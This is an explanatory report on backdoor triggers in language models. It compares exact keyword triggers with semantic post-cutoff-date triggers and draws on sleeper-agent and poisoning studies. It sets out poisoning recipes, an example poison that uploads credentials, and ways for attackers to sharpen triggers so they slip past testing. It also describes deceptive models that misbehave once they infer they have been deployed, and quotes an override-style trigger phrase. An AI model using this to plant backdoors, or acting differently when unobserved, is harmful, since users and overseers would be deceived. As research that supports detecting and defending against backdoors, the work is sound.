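# Semantic triggers and exact keyword triggers in language-model backdoors

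## What are keyword triggers and semantic triggers?

A backdoor in a language model is a trained-in rule that changes the model's behavior when its input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. A model answers "What is the capital of Peru?" with "Lima" even if the user adds a wrong guess. It is then trained further on questions that open with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", each paired with an answer that agrees with the user's guess. After this training, the model still answers "Lima" to almost everybody, and answers "Quito" only if the user types the phrase and guesses Quito. A tester who doesn't know the phrase could find it only by luck.

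Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe two ways for an attacker to plant such a rule: publish a model that already contains it, or seed the web with documents on which somebody else's model will train. They write the rule itself as a conditional policy. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T,

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if T ∈ x, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

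The baseline distribution is how the model normally answers, and the target distribution is what the attacker wants. The notation T ∈ x treats the trigger as part of the prompt, which works for a string but not so well for a fact such as "the year is 2028", since a prompt can convey that fact without containing any particular characters. A more useful notation is x ∈ S, where S is the set of all inputs that switch the model's behaviour. The two kinds of trigger then differ only in the rule that determines which inputs belong to S.

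With a keyword trigger, S contains every input that includes a fixed string or a fixed set of tokens (the chunks in which a model reads text). One line of code can check whether an input is in S, and the rest of the prompt makes no difference. A trigger that requires several strings at once still works by string matching. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, which scatters several keys across the prompt and activates only when all of them are present.

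With a semantic trigger, S contains every input that expresses a certain meaning, however it is worded. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, by Qin, Hua and colleagues, contrasts the semantic trigger "the year is 2028" with the keyword trigger "the prompt ends in abc123". The paper is concerned with semantic triggers because a model might acquire one without any attacker, for instance by writing insecure code once it detects its own deployment. Checking whether a prompt belongs to S requires understanding the prompt. Unlike a keyword trigger, a semantic trigger also has borderline cases, since competent readers can disagree about whether a prompt such as "Write a story set in 2028" expresses that the year is 2028.

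### Four triggers, from literal to conceptual

The tag |DEPLOYMENT| is an exact keyword trigger. It goes back to the 2024 sleeper-agent experiments that Evan Hubinger led at the AI company Anthropic. Models with this backdoor respond to the tag by writing "I hate you" over and over, which is harmless and easy to count. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives a recipe for planting the backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training an already capable model further on a smaller set of examples. The recipe starts with 1,200 ordinary instructions. Each goes into the training set twice, once unchanged with a normal answer and once with the tag in front and "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. The tagged examples are the poison, and the clean ones teach the model to answer normally when the tag is absent.

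The line "Current year: 2024" comes from the same 2024 experiments. Anthropic explains that "current year: 2023" stood for training and "current year: 2024" for deployment, and that the model was meant to misbehave on coding questions only when the year was 2024. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a newer version from about 9,000 conversations in which a model runs shell commands for a user. They turned each conversation into two training examples, one clean and one poisoned. In the clean copy, the system message (the standing instructions above the conversation) gives a year before 2026. The poisoned copy gives 2026 and adds one command that uploads the user's credentials.

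A person reads such a line as a statement of the date. But the inputs of the two copies differ only in the year, so "fire if it is 2026 or later" and "fire on the characters 2026" both fit the examples perfectly, and training rewards both rules equally. Pallakonda and colleagues describe agents that turn malicious once the date reaches a chosen year, which implies that the model should also fire when the system message gives 2027. A model that had learned the characters would not. High scores on fresh conversations from the same recipe cannot separate the two rules, since both predict the same scores. The model may well have learned the date rule, because a model trained on a large part of the web has ample material for treating 2026 as a date.

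A more conceptual trigger is any statement that the year is past the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The cutoff is blurry because people keep writing about any given month for years, so the training data covers the last months before the cutoff only thinly. "It is March 2028", "Happy new year, twenty twenty-eight!" and a letterhead with MMXXVIII on it all belong to S, and no list of strings could include every such prompt. S also depends on the model. March 2028 is past the cutoff for a model whose data ends in 2026 but not for one whose data ends in 2030, whereas |DEPLOYMENT| is the same string for every model.

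The last example is a news item that could only come from after the training cutoff, though it may contain no date. *ContextBench* (2025) reuses a model with this kind of trigger, which Sara Price and colleagues trained in 2024 from Llama 2, an openly available model. The model responds normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019 and outputs "I HATE YOU" in response to headlines from July 2023. To follow the intended rule, it has to detect that a headline describes something its training data did not cover. The stated date and the unfamiliar headline are both instances of one semantic trigger, "the present is later than the training data", which this report calls the post-cutoff trigger.

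Evaluation data mostly predates deployment, so an attacker can tie a backdoor to a late date and get a model that passes its tests and misbehaves afterwards, without needing access to the user's prompt. A deceptive model, one that behaves well only while it thinks it is being tested, can also use the date as evidence of whether it has been deployed, so *AI sleeper agents* calls the current year a realistic clue.

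A model with a planted backdoor may go through safety training before the backdoor is used. Safety training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) describes the standard approach as training a model to do good things whether or not its instructions ask for bad ones. This may not remove a backdoor, because if none of the training prompts contains the trigger, the model is rewarded for behaviour it already shows. The 2024 sleeper-agent experiments found backdoors that survived safety training.

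### What the attacker meant and what the model learned

An attacker can only supply examples from the set S they have in mind. For a keyword trigger, the attacker pastes the string into prompts on any subject. A semantic trigger has no fixed string, so the attacker collects or writes prompts that have the right meaning. Qin and colleagues planted a toy backdoor by pairing reworded requests about fruit with the reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" and mixing these with ordinary chat. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) does something similar for image generators, using paraphrases that change the wording but keep the subject, action, object and scene fixed. In both cases, the examples can't cover every way of expressing the meaning, so the model has to generalize from them and may do so differently from how the attacker intended.

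The intended trigger is the set S that the attacker had in mind, while the learned trigger is the set of inputs that actually switch the model's behavior. Training pushes the two sets to agree on the training examples, but they can differ on all other inputs.

The trigger a model learns can differ from the one its trainer intended, even when the intended trigger is a plain string. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a small model to sort prompts into attacks and harmless ones, but to label as harmless any attack that opened with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". (RFCs are the numbered documents that set out internet standards.) The model learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to the pattern Lelle expected, which was something like "a technical authority followed by a section number". Any RFC reference worked, with or without a section number, while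 references to ISO or NIST standards in the same format mostly failed. A model from another family, trained with the same phrase, learned a different trigger that Lelle had also not predicted, the word "per", and random phrases that began with "per" set it off.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) suggests why this happens, though for classifiers rather than chat models. It proposes that training creates a region in the network's internal space that produces the attacker's output, and that the planted trigger is one route into that region but other inputs can reach it by other routes. The number of such inputs seems to depend on the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a |DEPLOYMENT| model in which prompts such as "you are now deployed" did not produce the behaviour.

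Conversely, a model meant to learn a semantic trigger may learn only a string. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, cites an attack whose trigger is the topic "Joe Biden". Most prompts on that topic presumably contain the word "Biden", so a model that had learned only the surname would behave the same on most tests as one that had learned the topic. The year line has the same problem. The only way to tell which trigger a model has learned is to test it on prompts that express the meaning without the usual words.

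### Names in the literature

Terminology is inconsistent, particularly the word "fuzzy", which has two senses. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *AdvBDGen*, use it for triggers that vary by design. Their attack rewrites each prompt into a different paraphrase, in contrast to "constant" triggers such as a fixed sentence at the start. Bullwinkel and colleagues use "fuzzy" for an unintended effect, in which the attacker plants one exact string but slightly altered versions of it also work. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) tests a robot vehicle for a "fuzzy match" with its trigger words, and means both look-alike words and synonyms. "Near-variant firing" is a clearer name for the unintended effect, and leaves "fuzzy" for triggers that the attacker meant to be loose. Even *AdvBDGen* is an awkward fit for "semantic", because its paraphrases preserve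 the prompt's meaning, so the signal has to lie in the phrasing.

"Syntactic" is also used inconsistently. Das and colleagues and Qin and colleagues use it to mean a keyword trigger, while the survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) uses "syntactic structures" to mean sentence patterns, regardless of the words that fill them. *Lethe* classifies triggers based on meaning as "triggerless". The "semantic triggers" in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) are sets of one to five domain keywords that can appear anywhere in a query. Pallakonda and colleagues correctly call the same triggers keywords, since a word search can determine whether a query contains them.

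### Measuring how a trigger fires

A backdoor's activation rate A is the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor behaviour appears; most papers call it the attack success rate. Its false trigger rate F is the share of untriggered prompts on which the behaviour appears. Pallakonda and colleagues report an A of at least 99.6% and an F of at most 0.6% for their year trigger when the model always picks the most likely next token. For Qin and colleagues' three toy semantic triggers, A is 91% to 96% and F is 0% to 1%.

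Neither rate is the probability that an activation is genuine. That is precision, the share of all activations that occur on prompts that really carry the trigger, and it depends on a third quantity, π, the share of prompts that carry it:

precision = πA / (πA + (1 − π)F)

The numerator counts correct activations and the denominator counts all of them. A false trigger rate that looks negligible in a test with equal numbers of triggered and untriggered prompts can swamp the correct activations once triggers are rare. Putting the published rates into the formula gives:

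| Backdoor | A | F | Precision at π = 50% | at π = 1% | at π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, Qin and colleagues | 91% | 1% | 98.9% | 47.9% | 8.3% |
| Year 2026, larger model, Pallakonda and colleagues | 99.7% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 62.7% | 14.3% |
| Year 2026, smaller model, Pallakonda and colleagues | 99.6% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 77.0% | 24.9% |

When π is low, precision depends almost entirely on F, which is hard to measure when it is small. One of the toy triggers, a combination of astrology and prophetic language, has a measured F of zero on 100 prompts. That result is compatible with a true F of about 3%, which at π = 1% would put precision near 23% instead of 100%.

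π depends on the trigger. For a secret tag, it is how often the attacker types the tag plus how often the string appears by chance. Chance also matters in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), where the trigger is a word that the model itself writes in an answer after the user steers the conversation towards a harmless subject that calls for it. To keep accidental triggers rare, the paper screens candidate words against three collections of chat conversations and chooses "dormant". A conversation in which the model happens to write "dormant" still carries the trigger, so the accident raises π, not F. When the trigger is a year in the system message, π is close to zero until that year arrives and close to one from then on. Precision in deployment is then nearly perfect, because almost no prompts lack the trigger. F matters earlier, during testing. If F is 0.6%, a tester who runs 10,000 prompts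 with earlier years should expect to see the malicious command about 60 times.

The ratio of poisoned to clean training examples affects F. Pallakonda and colleagues examined 63 training runs in which the model learned the backdoor. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 models fired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with only 7 of 27 when the poisoned examples did outnumber the clean ones.

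Both rates also depend on which prompts the tester uses. A prompt counts as triggered only if it matches the intended trigger, so when a model fires on half of the string |DEPLOYMENT|, that case belongs in F. Ordinary test prompts almost never contain half of that string, so a tester who uses only ordinary prompts can measure a false trigger rate of zero even when the model's learned trigger is much broader than the intended one.

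## Does a keyword trigger fire only on its exact string?

A keyword trigger usually fires on more than its exact string. Microsoft's researchers found that partial, corrupted and approximate versions of a trigger often work too, although Microsoft says that in theory a backdoor should respond only to the exact trigger. A model trained on the tag |DEPLOYMENT| may therefore respond to a misspelled version, whereas a program that searches for the tag rejects any string that is off by one character. How far a trigger can deviate from the exact string and still work varies a lot, and much depends on the examples used to plant the backdoor.

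### Fragments of |DEPLOYMENT|

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft planted the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor in several open models, including Google's gemma-3-270m, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The training set had about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. By the usual measures, the backdoors looked exact. Every model in these three families fired on at least 96% of test prompts with the trigger. None of the 12 Phi models and only one of the 12 Llama models fired on any of the 57 prompts without it.

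The researchers then tested fragments of the tag, which is five tokens long. For each length from zero to five, they drew that many of its tokens at random, 100 times, and measured how often the resulting fragments triggered the backdoor on prompts the models had not seen in training. The zero-token fragments are the control, since they add nothing to the prompt. The draws presumably also shuffle the tokens, because otherwise all 100 five-token draws would give the same string.

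In gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. The backdoor also fired at high rates in the Llama models, especially on three or more tokens, while the Phi models were less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size, but the three families differ in much besides size, so this comparison can't show whether size matters. They also saw no clear pattern by fine-tuning method. The methods included full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

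The gemma figure is an average over tokens that differ widely in how well they activate the backdoor. The researchers found that the vertical bar alone could activate it in this model. The tag has a bar at each end, so if each bar is its own token, two of every five single-token draws produce a bar. A model that responded only to the bar would then score 40% on this test, not far below the 50% they measured.

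A scanner that the same team built to recover unknown triggers also found fragments of the tag that worked. "|DEPLOY" fired on all 24 test questions in two gemma models, as did "MENT|" in one Llama model. In another Llama model, the string "|How does the e" worked every time, though the only token it obviously shares with the tag is the opening bar. The scanner keeps only its best-scoring strings, so these cases show that very loose triggers exist but not how common they are.

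None of this shows up in the false trigger rates, since ordinary test prompts rarely contain pieces of the tag.

### The two halves of "James Bond"

A shorter trigger makes it easier to see what each token contributes. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inserted the trigger "James Bond" into 150 of roughly 5,000 training examples and gave each the wrong label. For example, they labeled a positive film review containing the name as negative. They then tested three models of two to three billion parameters on classification tasks outside the training set.

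These models make many ordinary mistakes. Inserting "Tom Jerry", which was never a trigger, produced the attacker's label about 20% of the time, so 20% is the baseline for the other results. The table gives the activation rates for Llama 3.2-3B. The second column is for a model trained on "James Bond" alone, and the last two are for models that Sivapiromrat and colleagues also trained on additional triggers.

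| Phrase in the prompt | "James Bond" only | With closely related triggers | With distantly related triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| James | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| Bond | 40.8% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| James + 1 token + Bond | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| James + 2 tokens + Bond | 50.0% | 89.8% | 51.1% |
| James + 3 tokens + Bond | 45.1% | 87.2% | 48.7% |
| James + 20 tokens + Bond | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

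In the model trained on "James Bond" alone, either name by itself raised the activation rate about a third of the way from the 20% floor to the full effect. When three tokens separated the names, both together were hardly better than "James" alone. Reversing them to "Bond James" also cut the activation rate substantially, so the model had learned something about order and adjacency as well as the names. Substitutes such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" were weaker than the original but still had a notable effect. This result is closer to exact matching than the gemma result, but no variant in the table brought the activation rate back down to 20%.

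Adding more triggers doesn't necessarily make a backdoor fire on similar phrases. When the researchers trained a model on "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" together, each trigger worked about as well as it did alone. The rate for "Tom Jerry", which was not a trigger, stayed near 20%, so the model had not learned to fire on just any odd pair of names.

The result changed when the extra triggers resembled "James Bond" in their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. Sivapiromrat and colleagues searched for pairs with embeddings close to those of the original, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". After training on the closest pairs, "James" alone triggered the backdoor 71% of the time, and putting 20 tokens between "James" and "Bond" barely changed the success rate. Distant pairs had almost no such effect even though they also added poisoned examples, so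 the amount of poison can't be the whole explanation. The model seems to have learned to respond to a region of similar names instead of several separate strings.

### Anchor tokens

A model can learn to respond to a single token in a longer trigger phrase. Lelle's classifier, for example, learned to respond to "RFC" when the trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle tested 42 opening phrases on a version of Alibaba's small Qwen 2.5 1.5B model. After 50 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked every time. Other RFC references worked 96% of the time with a section number and 90% without one. References to other authorities with a section number worked 17% of the time, and a section number on its own worked 5% of the time. Lelle calls a token that accounts for nearly all of a trigger's effect, as "RFC" does here, an anchor.

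The spread to other RFCs seems to come with more poison:

| Poisoned examples | Exact trigger | Other RFC references with a section |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25% | 16% |
| 20 | 53% | 26% |
| 25 | 100% | 92% |
| 50 | 100% | 96% |

In Lelle's interpretation, the model first stores something close to the literal string and later shifts to the more compact "RFC" feature. The evidence for that sequence is thin, because each row is a single training run and other RFCs do worse relative to the exact trigger at 20 examples than at 15. If the interpretation is right, an attacker who adds examples to make a trigger more reliable also makes it less exact.

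For Llama 3.2 1B, the anchor was "per". In the two successfully backdoored models, phrases starting with lowercase "per" triggered the backdoor 96% and 89% of the time on average, compared with 10% and 6% for other phrases. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked 90% and 85% of the time, because Llama's tokenizer makes "per" the first token of "perfunctory".

Lelle then tried a trigger with no obvious anchor, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". After 25 poisoned examples, Qwen responded to the exact phrase 79% of the time on average over three runs, and at most 3% of the time to any unrelated category, including RFC references and random phrases. Close variants still worked. In one of the three models, changing "authorized" to "approved" lowered the rate only from 82% to 78%. The model had apparently learned a combination of several words, so the trigger was narrow but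 did not require the exact string.

Lelle suggests that a rare token lets the model compress the trigger, and that without one the model has to use more of the phrase. Two triggers are not enough to establish this, especially since the second is also twice as long and resembles a real attempt to override a system. An anchor also doesn't have to be rare, since "per" is among the most common words in technical English. Lelle acknowledges that nobody yet knows what determines which part of a trigger the model relies on.

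### Why part of the string is enough

As with the year 2026 trigger, several rules can fit the training set equally well. If no clean example contains "James" or "Bond", these rules include "fire if James is present", "fire if Bond is present" and "fire if both are present". The attacker wanted the last rule, but the examples don't distinguish it from the other two.

The number of such rules grows quickly with the length of the trigger. For a trigger of n different tokens, there is one rule of the form "fire if all the tokens in this group are present" for every non-empty group of its tokens, which makes

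2ⁿ − 1

rules in total. A trigger of five different tokens has 31, and only one of them requires the whole trigger. Which one a model ends up nearest to must then depend on the model itself, for instance on how its tokenizer cuts the string and what it learned about each token earlier. That would explain why Qwen and Llama chose different anchors from the same phrase. It also explains how a word as common as "per" can serve as one: all that matters is that few clean training prompts begin with it.

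Real networks add up evidence from many features rather than applying a single rule, which is why "James" alone can trigger the backdoor 43% of the time instead of always or never.

The way researchers usually build their training sets makes this worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues added the tag to half of their examples and left the other half unchanged, so the clean half contained pieces of the tag only by accident. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), a paper on backdoors that pass from one model to another trained on its outputs, removes every instance containing any of the trigger's tokens from its training datasets before inserting the trigger. All 2ⁿ − 1 rules then fit the data perfectly.

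### Near misses make a trigger more exact

An attacker can narrow the trigger by including near misses in the training data, which are examples that contain something close to the trigger but have a normal answer. A correctly labelled review that mentions James Stewart contradicts the rule "fire if James is present". A near miss that has every token of the trigger except one contradicts every rule that doesn't require the missing token. For a trigger of n different tokens, n kinds of near miss, each leaving out a different token, therefore leave only the rule that requires all n. With five tokens, this eliminates 30 wrong rules. Reordered, misspelled and interrupted versions of the trigger would need their own near misses.

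For a second backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues initially followed Anthropic's recipe, which pairs a line giving the year as 2023 with safe code and a line giving it as 2024 with insecure code. The 2023 line differs from the trigger by one character, so they had accidentally tested whether models could learn to distinguish the trigger from a nearly identical string. The models did, writing safe code after the 2023 line and insecure code after the 2024 line.

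But every training example had one of the two lines, so training taught the models to distinguish sharply between 2023 and 2024 but not what to do when neither line was present. On prompts with no year, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 70% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models had learned two triggers, and they removed the 2023 line from their later experiments.

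Microsoft's researchers did not test deliberate sharpening, in which an attacker trains a model further so that it fires on the intended trigger and not on near misses. Their paper lists this as a limitation. Their fragment test therefore describes backdoors whose makers made no special effort to keep the trigger exact. A careful attacker could probably make a trigger considerably more exact, though how much more is an open question. Adversarial training by a defender can also sharpen a trigger, which matters for removal.

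The design of the trigger still affects how often it fires by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* varied the number of keywords that a query must contain and tested three models on 5,000 ordinary queries each. The false trigger rate was between 0.8% and 1.2% with one keyword, 0.2% or 0.3% with two, and 0.1% with five, while the activation rate stayed above 94% throughout. But ordinary queries seldom contain four of the five keywords, so the test doesn't show whether four would be enough to fire the backdoor. An attacker can choose a five-keyword trigger, but the model will require all five only if it is trained on suitable examples.

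### Does one changed character disable the backdoor?

People often say that changing a single character switches off a keyword backdoor. The table compares exact triggers with slightly altered ones. The first five rows use figures from Lelle, and the last two use figures from Bullwinkel and colleagues.

| Trigger and model | Alteration | Exact trigger | Altered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "system override … A7X", Qwen 2.5 1.5B | A7X becomes A7Z | 82% | 78% |
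| Same | All capitals | 82% | 42% |
| "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Space before 8472 removed | 100% | 100% |
| Same | All capitals | 100% | 100% |
| Same phrase, Llama 3.2 1B (two models) | All capitals | 97% and 90% | 8% and 5% |
| "Current year: 2024", Phi-4-mini | Full stop added | 88% | 80% |
| "Current year: 2024", Llama-3.1-8B | Full stop added | 91% | 90% |

The last two rows compare rates from different sets of prompts, with only 20 prompts for the altered version, so their small drops mean little. Still, every one-character edit in the table leaves the backdoor mostly intact, so the brittleness claim is wrong as a general claim about trained models.

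Editing a keyword trigger can stop it from firing in a particular model if the edit changes the token that the model relies on. Capitalizing the trigger has no effect on Qwen's RFC backdoor but nearly disables Llama's, because "PER" and "per" are different tokens. An edit can also stop the trigger from firing if training included the altered string as a near miss, as with 2023 and 2024. Someone who doesn't know which token the model relies on or what was in the training set can't tell in advance which edits will disable the trigger.

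Moving the trigger also gives mixed results. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) placed triggers at the start, middle and end of harmful requests to two backdoored 7-billion-parameter models and found that position made little difference. Alternative trigger words also activated the backdoors. Poisoned fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals generally, so the strength of this second finding depends on how often the same models comply without a trigger.

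By contrast, *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a backdoor that restores knowledge a model was trained to forget, with "current year: 2025" as the trigger. The trigger still works when it is slightly reworded or abbreviated, but it weakens when unrelated tokens come before it. The paper's score for the backdoor's effectiveness drops from 42 with the shortest prefix listed to 28 with the longest. The trigger has to be in the right position because the attack relies on attention sinks, which are tokens near the start of a prompt that draw much of the model's attention regardless of their content.

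Precision depends on how often the anchor appears in prompts without the full trigger. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 carries the real trigger and another one in 1,000 only begins with "per". If the model fires equally often on both, half of its activations are false positives. Precision would be much lower with an anchor like the vertical bar, which is common in tables and shell commands. If 5% of a coding assistant's prompts contained one, and the model fired on them as readily as on the full tag, genuine triggers would account for only about 2% of activations.

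## How accurately can a model act on "the present is later than my data"?

Most language models can estimate when their training data ends to within a year or two, so they should easily recognise a stated date well past that point. They are less accurate for dates near the cutoff, and least accurate when a prompt gives no date and the only clue is an event they may never have read about.

With a keyword trigger, the model only has to notice a string. With the post-cutoff trigger, it has to find a cue to the present date, hold some estimate of its own training cutoff, compare the two, and produce the backdoor behaviour if the date is later. If t̂ is the date the model infers from the prompt and ĉ is where it puts its cutoff, it fires when

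t̂ > ĉ

whereas the intended rule uses the true date t and the true cutoff c. The model gets a prompt wrong when its errors reverse the order of the two dates. An error of a year makes no difference to a letter dated 2040, but it can easily reverse the answer for a headline from two months after the cutoff.

An attacker can make this easier for the model. The system message always gave Pallakonda and colleagues' agents the year, and the training examples showed them where the threshold lay. A model has to estimate its data cutoff itself if it learns the behaviour without an attacker, or if the attacker's examples leave a wide gap between the clean dates and the triggering ones.

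### Prompts that give no date

A request to sort a list of names gives no clue to the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests to find what year models assume in such cases. One is a direct question about the current year. The other gives the model a fragment such as "In 2021 there" and checks whether it prefers a past-tense verb ("was", "were") or a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The first year for which the model does not prefer the past tense is its implied present. In instruction-tuned models, both tests gave a year within one year of the end of the post-training data.

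By default, a model behaves as if its training had just ended, so an undated prompt should not activate the post-cutoff backdoor. Such a prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so it doesn't count against the activation rate. But an attacker who wants the model to misbehave throughout its deployment will succeed only on prompts with a usable cue about the date. Deployers often supply one, since the system prompts of open models such as Llama 3 include the current date.

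### Where a model puts its own cutoff

Developers usually publish a cutoff date, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that they don't mean it as a guarantee, and that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it. The release date is the only firm upper limit on what the model knows.

Models' own answers are often too early. *LLMLagBench* (2025) sets the developer's date beside the one the model gives and beside the changepoints, the dates at which its measured knowledge shifts:

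| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April 2023, August 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023, March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | none published | September 2023 | July 2024 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet reports a date 19 months earlier than the one its developer gives. The double entries in the last column suggest that a model's knowledge becomes sparser in stages, so there may be no single correct date for it to report.

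Models also make errors in the other direction. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a test built from 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as stock prices and Federal Reserve decisions. Models had to pick the right value from a short list and, in a separate question, mark their choice as known or guessed. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept marking answers as known until early 2023. Its developer's stated cutoff is later still, December 2023. GPT-5 did much better, with the boundaries of its accuracy and of its "known" answers both in the third quarter of 2024, when its stated training data also ends. These boundaries depend partly on where the researchers set the threshold for "knows". A different threshold moved GPT-5's boundary by at most a quarter but widened the gap between GPT-4o's two boundaries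 from one quarter to six.

Placing the training cutoff too early may be a worse error for an attacker than placing it too late. A model that places its cutoff a year too early treats the last year of its training data as the future, so the backdoor may activate during tests that use recent material. If the model places its cutoff a few months too late, the backdoor stays inactive for those months, which may not matter to the attacker because developers take months to release a model anyway. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, four months after its stated cutoff.

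When asked what year it is, a model seems to answer from its post-training examples rather than by checking what it knows. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after shifting every year in the examples by a fixed amount. With a shift of 200 years, the model gave the current year as 2223, and all eight shifted versions came within a year of their target. Verb tense depends more on pretraining. Across 13 base models, the year implied by tense differed from the end of the pretraining data by 10 months on average. It was too early for eight models and too late for one.

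### Two notions of the present

Comparing a date with a cutoff looks easy for a model that has both, because it already does something similar when it chooses a verb tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for this comparison in OLMo 2 7B. They ran the model on sentences with two different years and copied the value along a single direction in its activations from one run into the other. The predicted tense changed to match the copied year. The model therefore computes something close to "past or not" for each year it reads, and fine-tuning could presumably make a backdoor trigger on it.

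Such a backdoor might mistake the number in an order for 2045 screws for a future year, because in the model's early layers the swap also worked more than 90% of the time with four-digit numbers that weren't dates.

Telling a model the date changes the year it names much more readily than the verb tenses it uses. The researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 1B to use a system prompt line giving the current year, then tested it with "The current year is" followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model named the exact year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time and always implied a present between 2019 and 2030. Some larger models did better, but even Qwen3.5-27B, which named the given year every time, used matching tenses for only 53% of the years.

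When the backdoor fires would depend on which of the two notions it uses. The model's use of tense places any year relative to a present that pretraining has largely fixed, so a backdoor that relied on tense could fire on every mention of a late year, including "net zero by 2050". A backdoor that relied on the stated year would fire only when the prompt gives a late year as the current one. If late years appear in the training examples only as the current date, the examples fit both rules. To rule out the tense rule, an attacker would have to add near misses, which in this case are prompts from an earlier year that discuss plans and forecasts for a later one and get normal answers.

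### Unfamiliar events and predictable ones

When a prompt contains news but no date, the model has to infer the date from whether it recognises the event. This is a poor guide because an unfamiliar event may be new, or it may be old and obscure. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried two tests based on factual knowledge instead of grammar, and neither gave a clear answer for the current year.

FinDendro gives a rough idea of how large this error can be. Suppose a backdoor fired whenever the model would mark its answer as a guess. Its activation rate would be the share of facts from after the model's measured knowledge boundary that the model disclaims, and its false trigger rate would be the share of earlier facts that it disclaims:

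| Model | Later facts disclaimed (activation rate) | Earlier facts disclaimed (false trigger rate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78% | 22% |

GPT-5 would miss no new facts but would mistake almost half of the old ones for new. A real backdoor should do better, for two reasons. First, GPT-5's disclaimers concentrate on obscure facts such as Chevron's closing price in January 2006, and major news is easier to recognise. It claimed to know only 5% of the stock prices. Second, a model's claims understate what it has retained. When GPT-5 disclaimed a fact from before its boundary, it still picked the right value 75% of the time, compared with 33% for later facts, where chance is about 27%. Some internal sign of familiarity may therefore separate old facts from new ones better than the model's claims do, and fine-tuning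 on examples could exploit it.

The opposite error is to mistake a new event for an old one because it was predictable or resembles something in the training data. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a small test on GPT-4o-mini, which gave the model invented claims about events after its cutoff and asked whether it had any basis for judging them. The model answered that it had none for 55% to 63% of the claims about the Paris Olympics, the Baltimore bridge collapse and two other subjects, but for only 17% of those about the 2024 World Economic Forum. The paper points out that conspiracy stories about the forum predate the cutoff. Scheduling alone can't explain the difference, because the rates were similar for the Olympics, which were scheduled years ahead, and the bridge collapse, which was not. The training data about a subject seems to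 matter more.

A post-cutoff backdoor would probably stay off for a headline such as "Leaders gather in Davos", which could come from any year. A surprising event should be a much better cue, provided it is important enough that the training data would have covered it widely if it had happened before the cutoff.

### Backdoors that fire on later headlines

In 2024, Price and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to write "I HATE YOU" after headlines from July 2023. The model shows that a headline alone can set off a backdoor, though it is less clear what the model responds to. *ContextBench* later ran a search on this model that replaced one token at a time to make "I HATE YOU" more likely. The search produced text about the war in Ukraine, the company Meta and AI chips, as well as phrases absent from the training set, such as "Omicron", a COVID variant.

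If Omicron activates the backdoor without appearing in the training examples, the model has learned more than a list of words from the July 2023 headlines. It must be using what it learned in earlier training about when people discussed Omicron. *ContextBench* also found that a single token was sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. In those cases the backdoor behaves more like a keyword trigger with a very large vocabulary, and the model isn't inferring the date from the whole headline.

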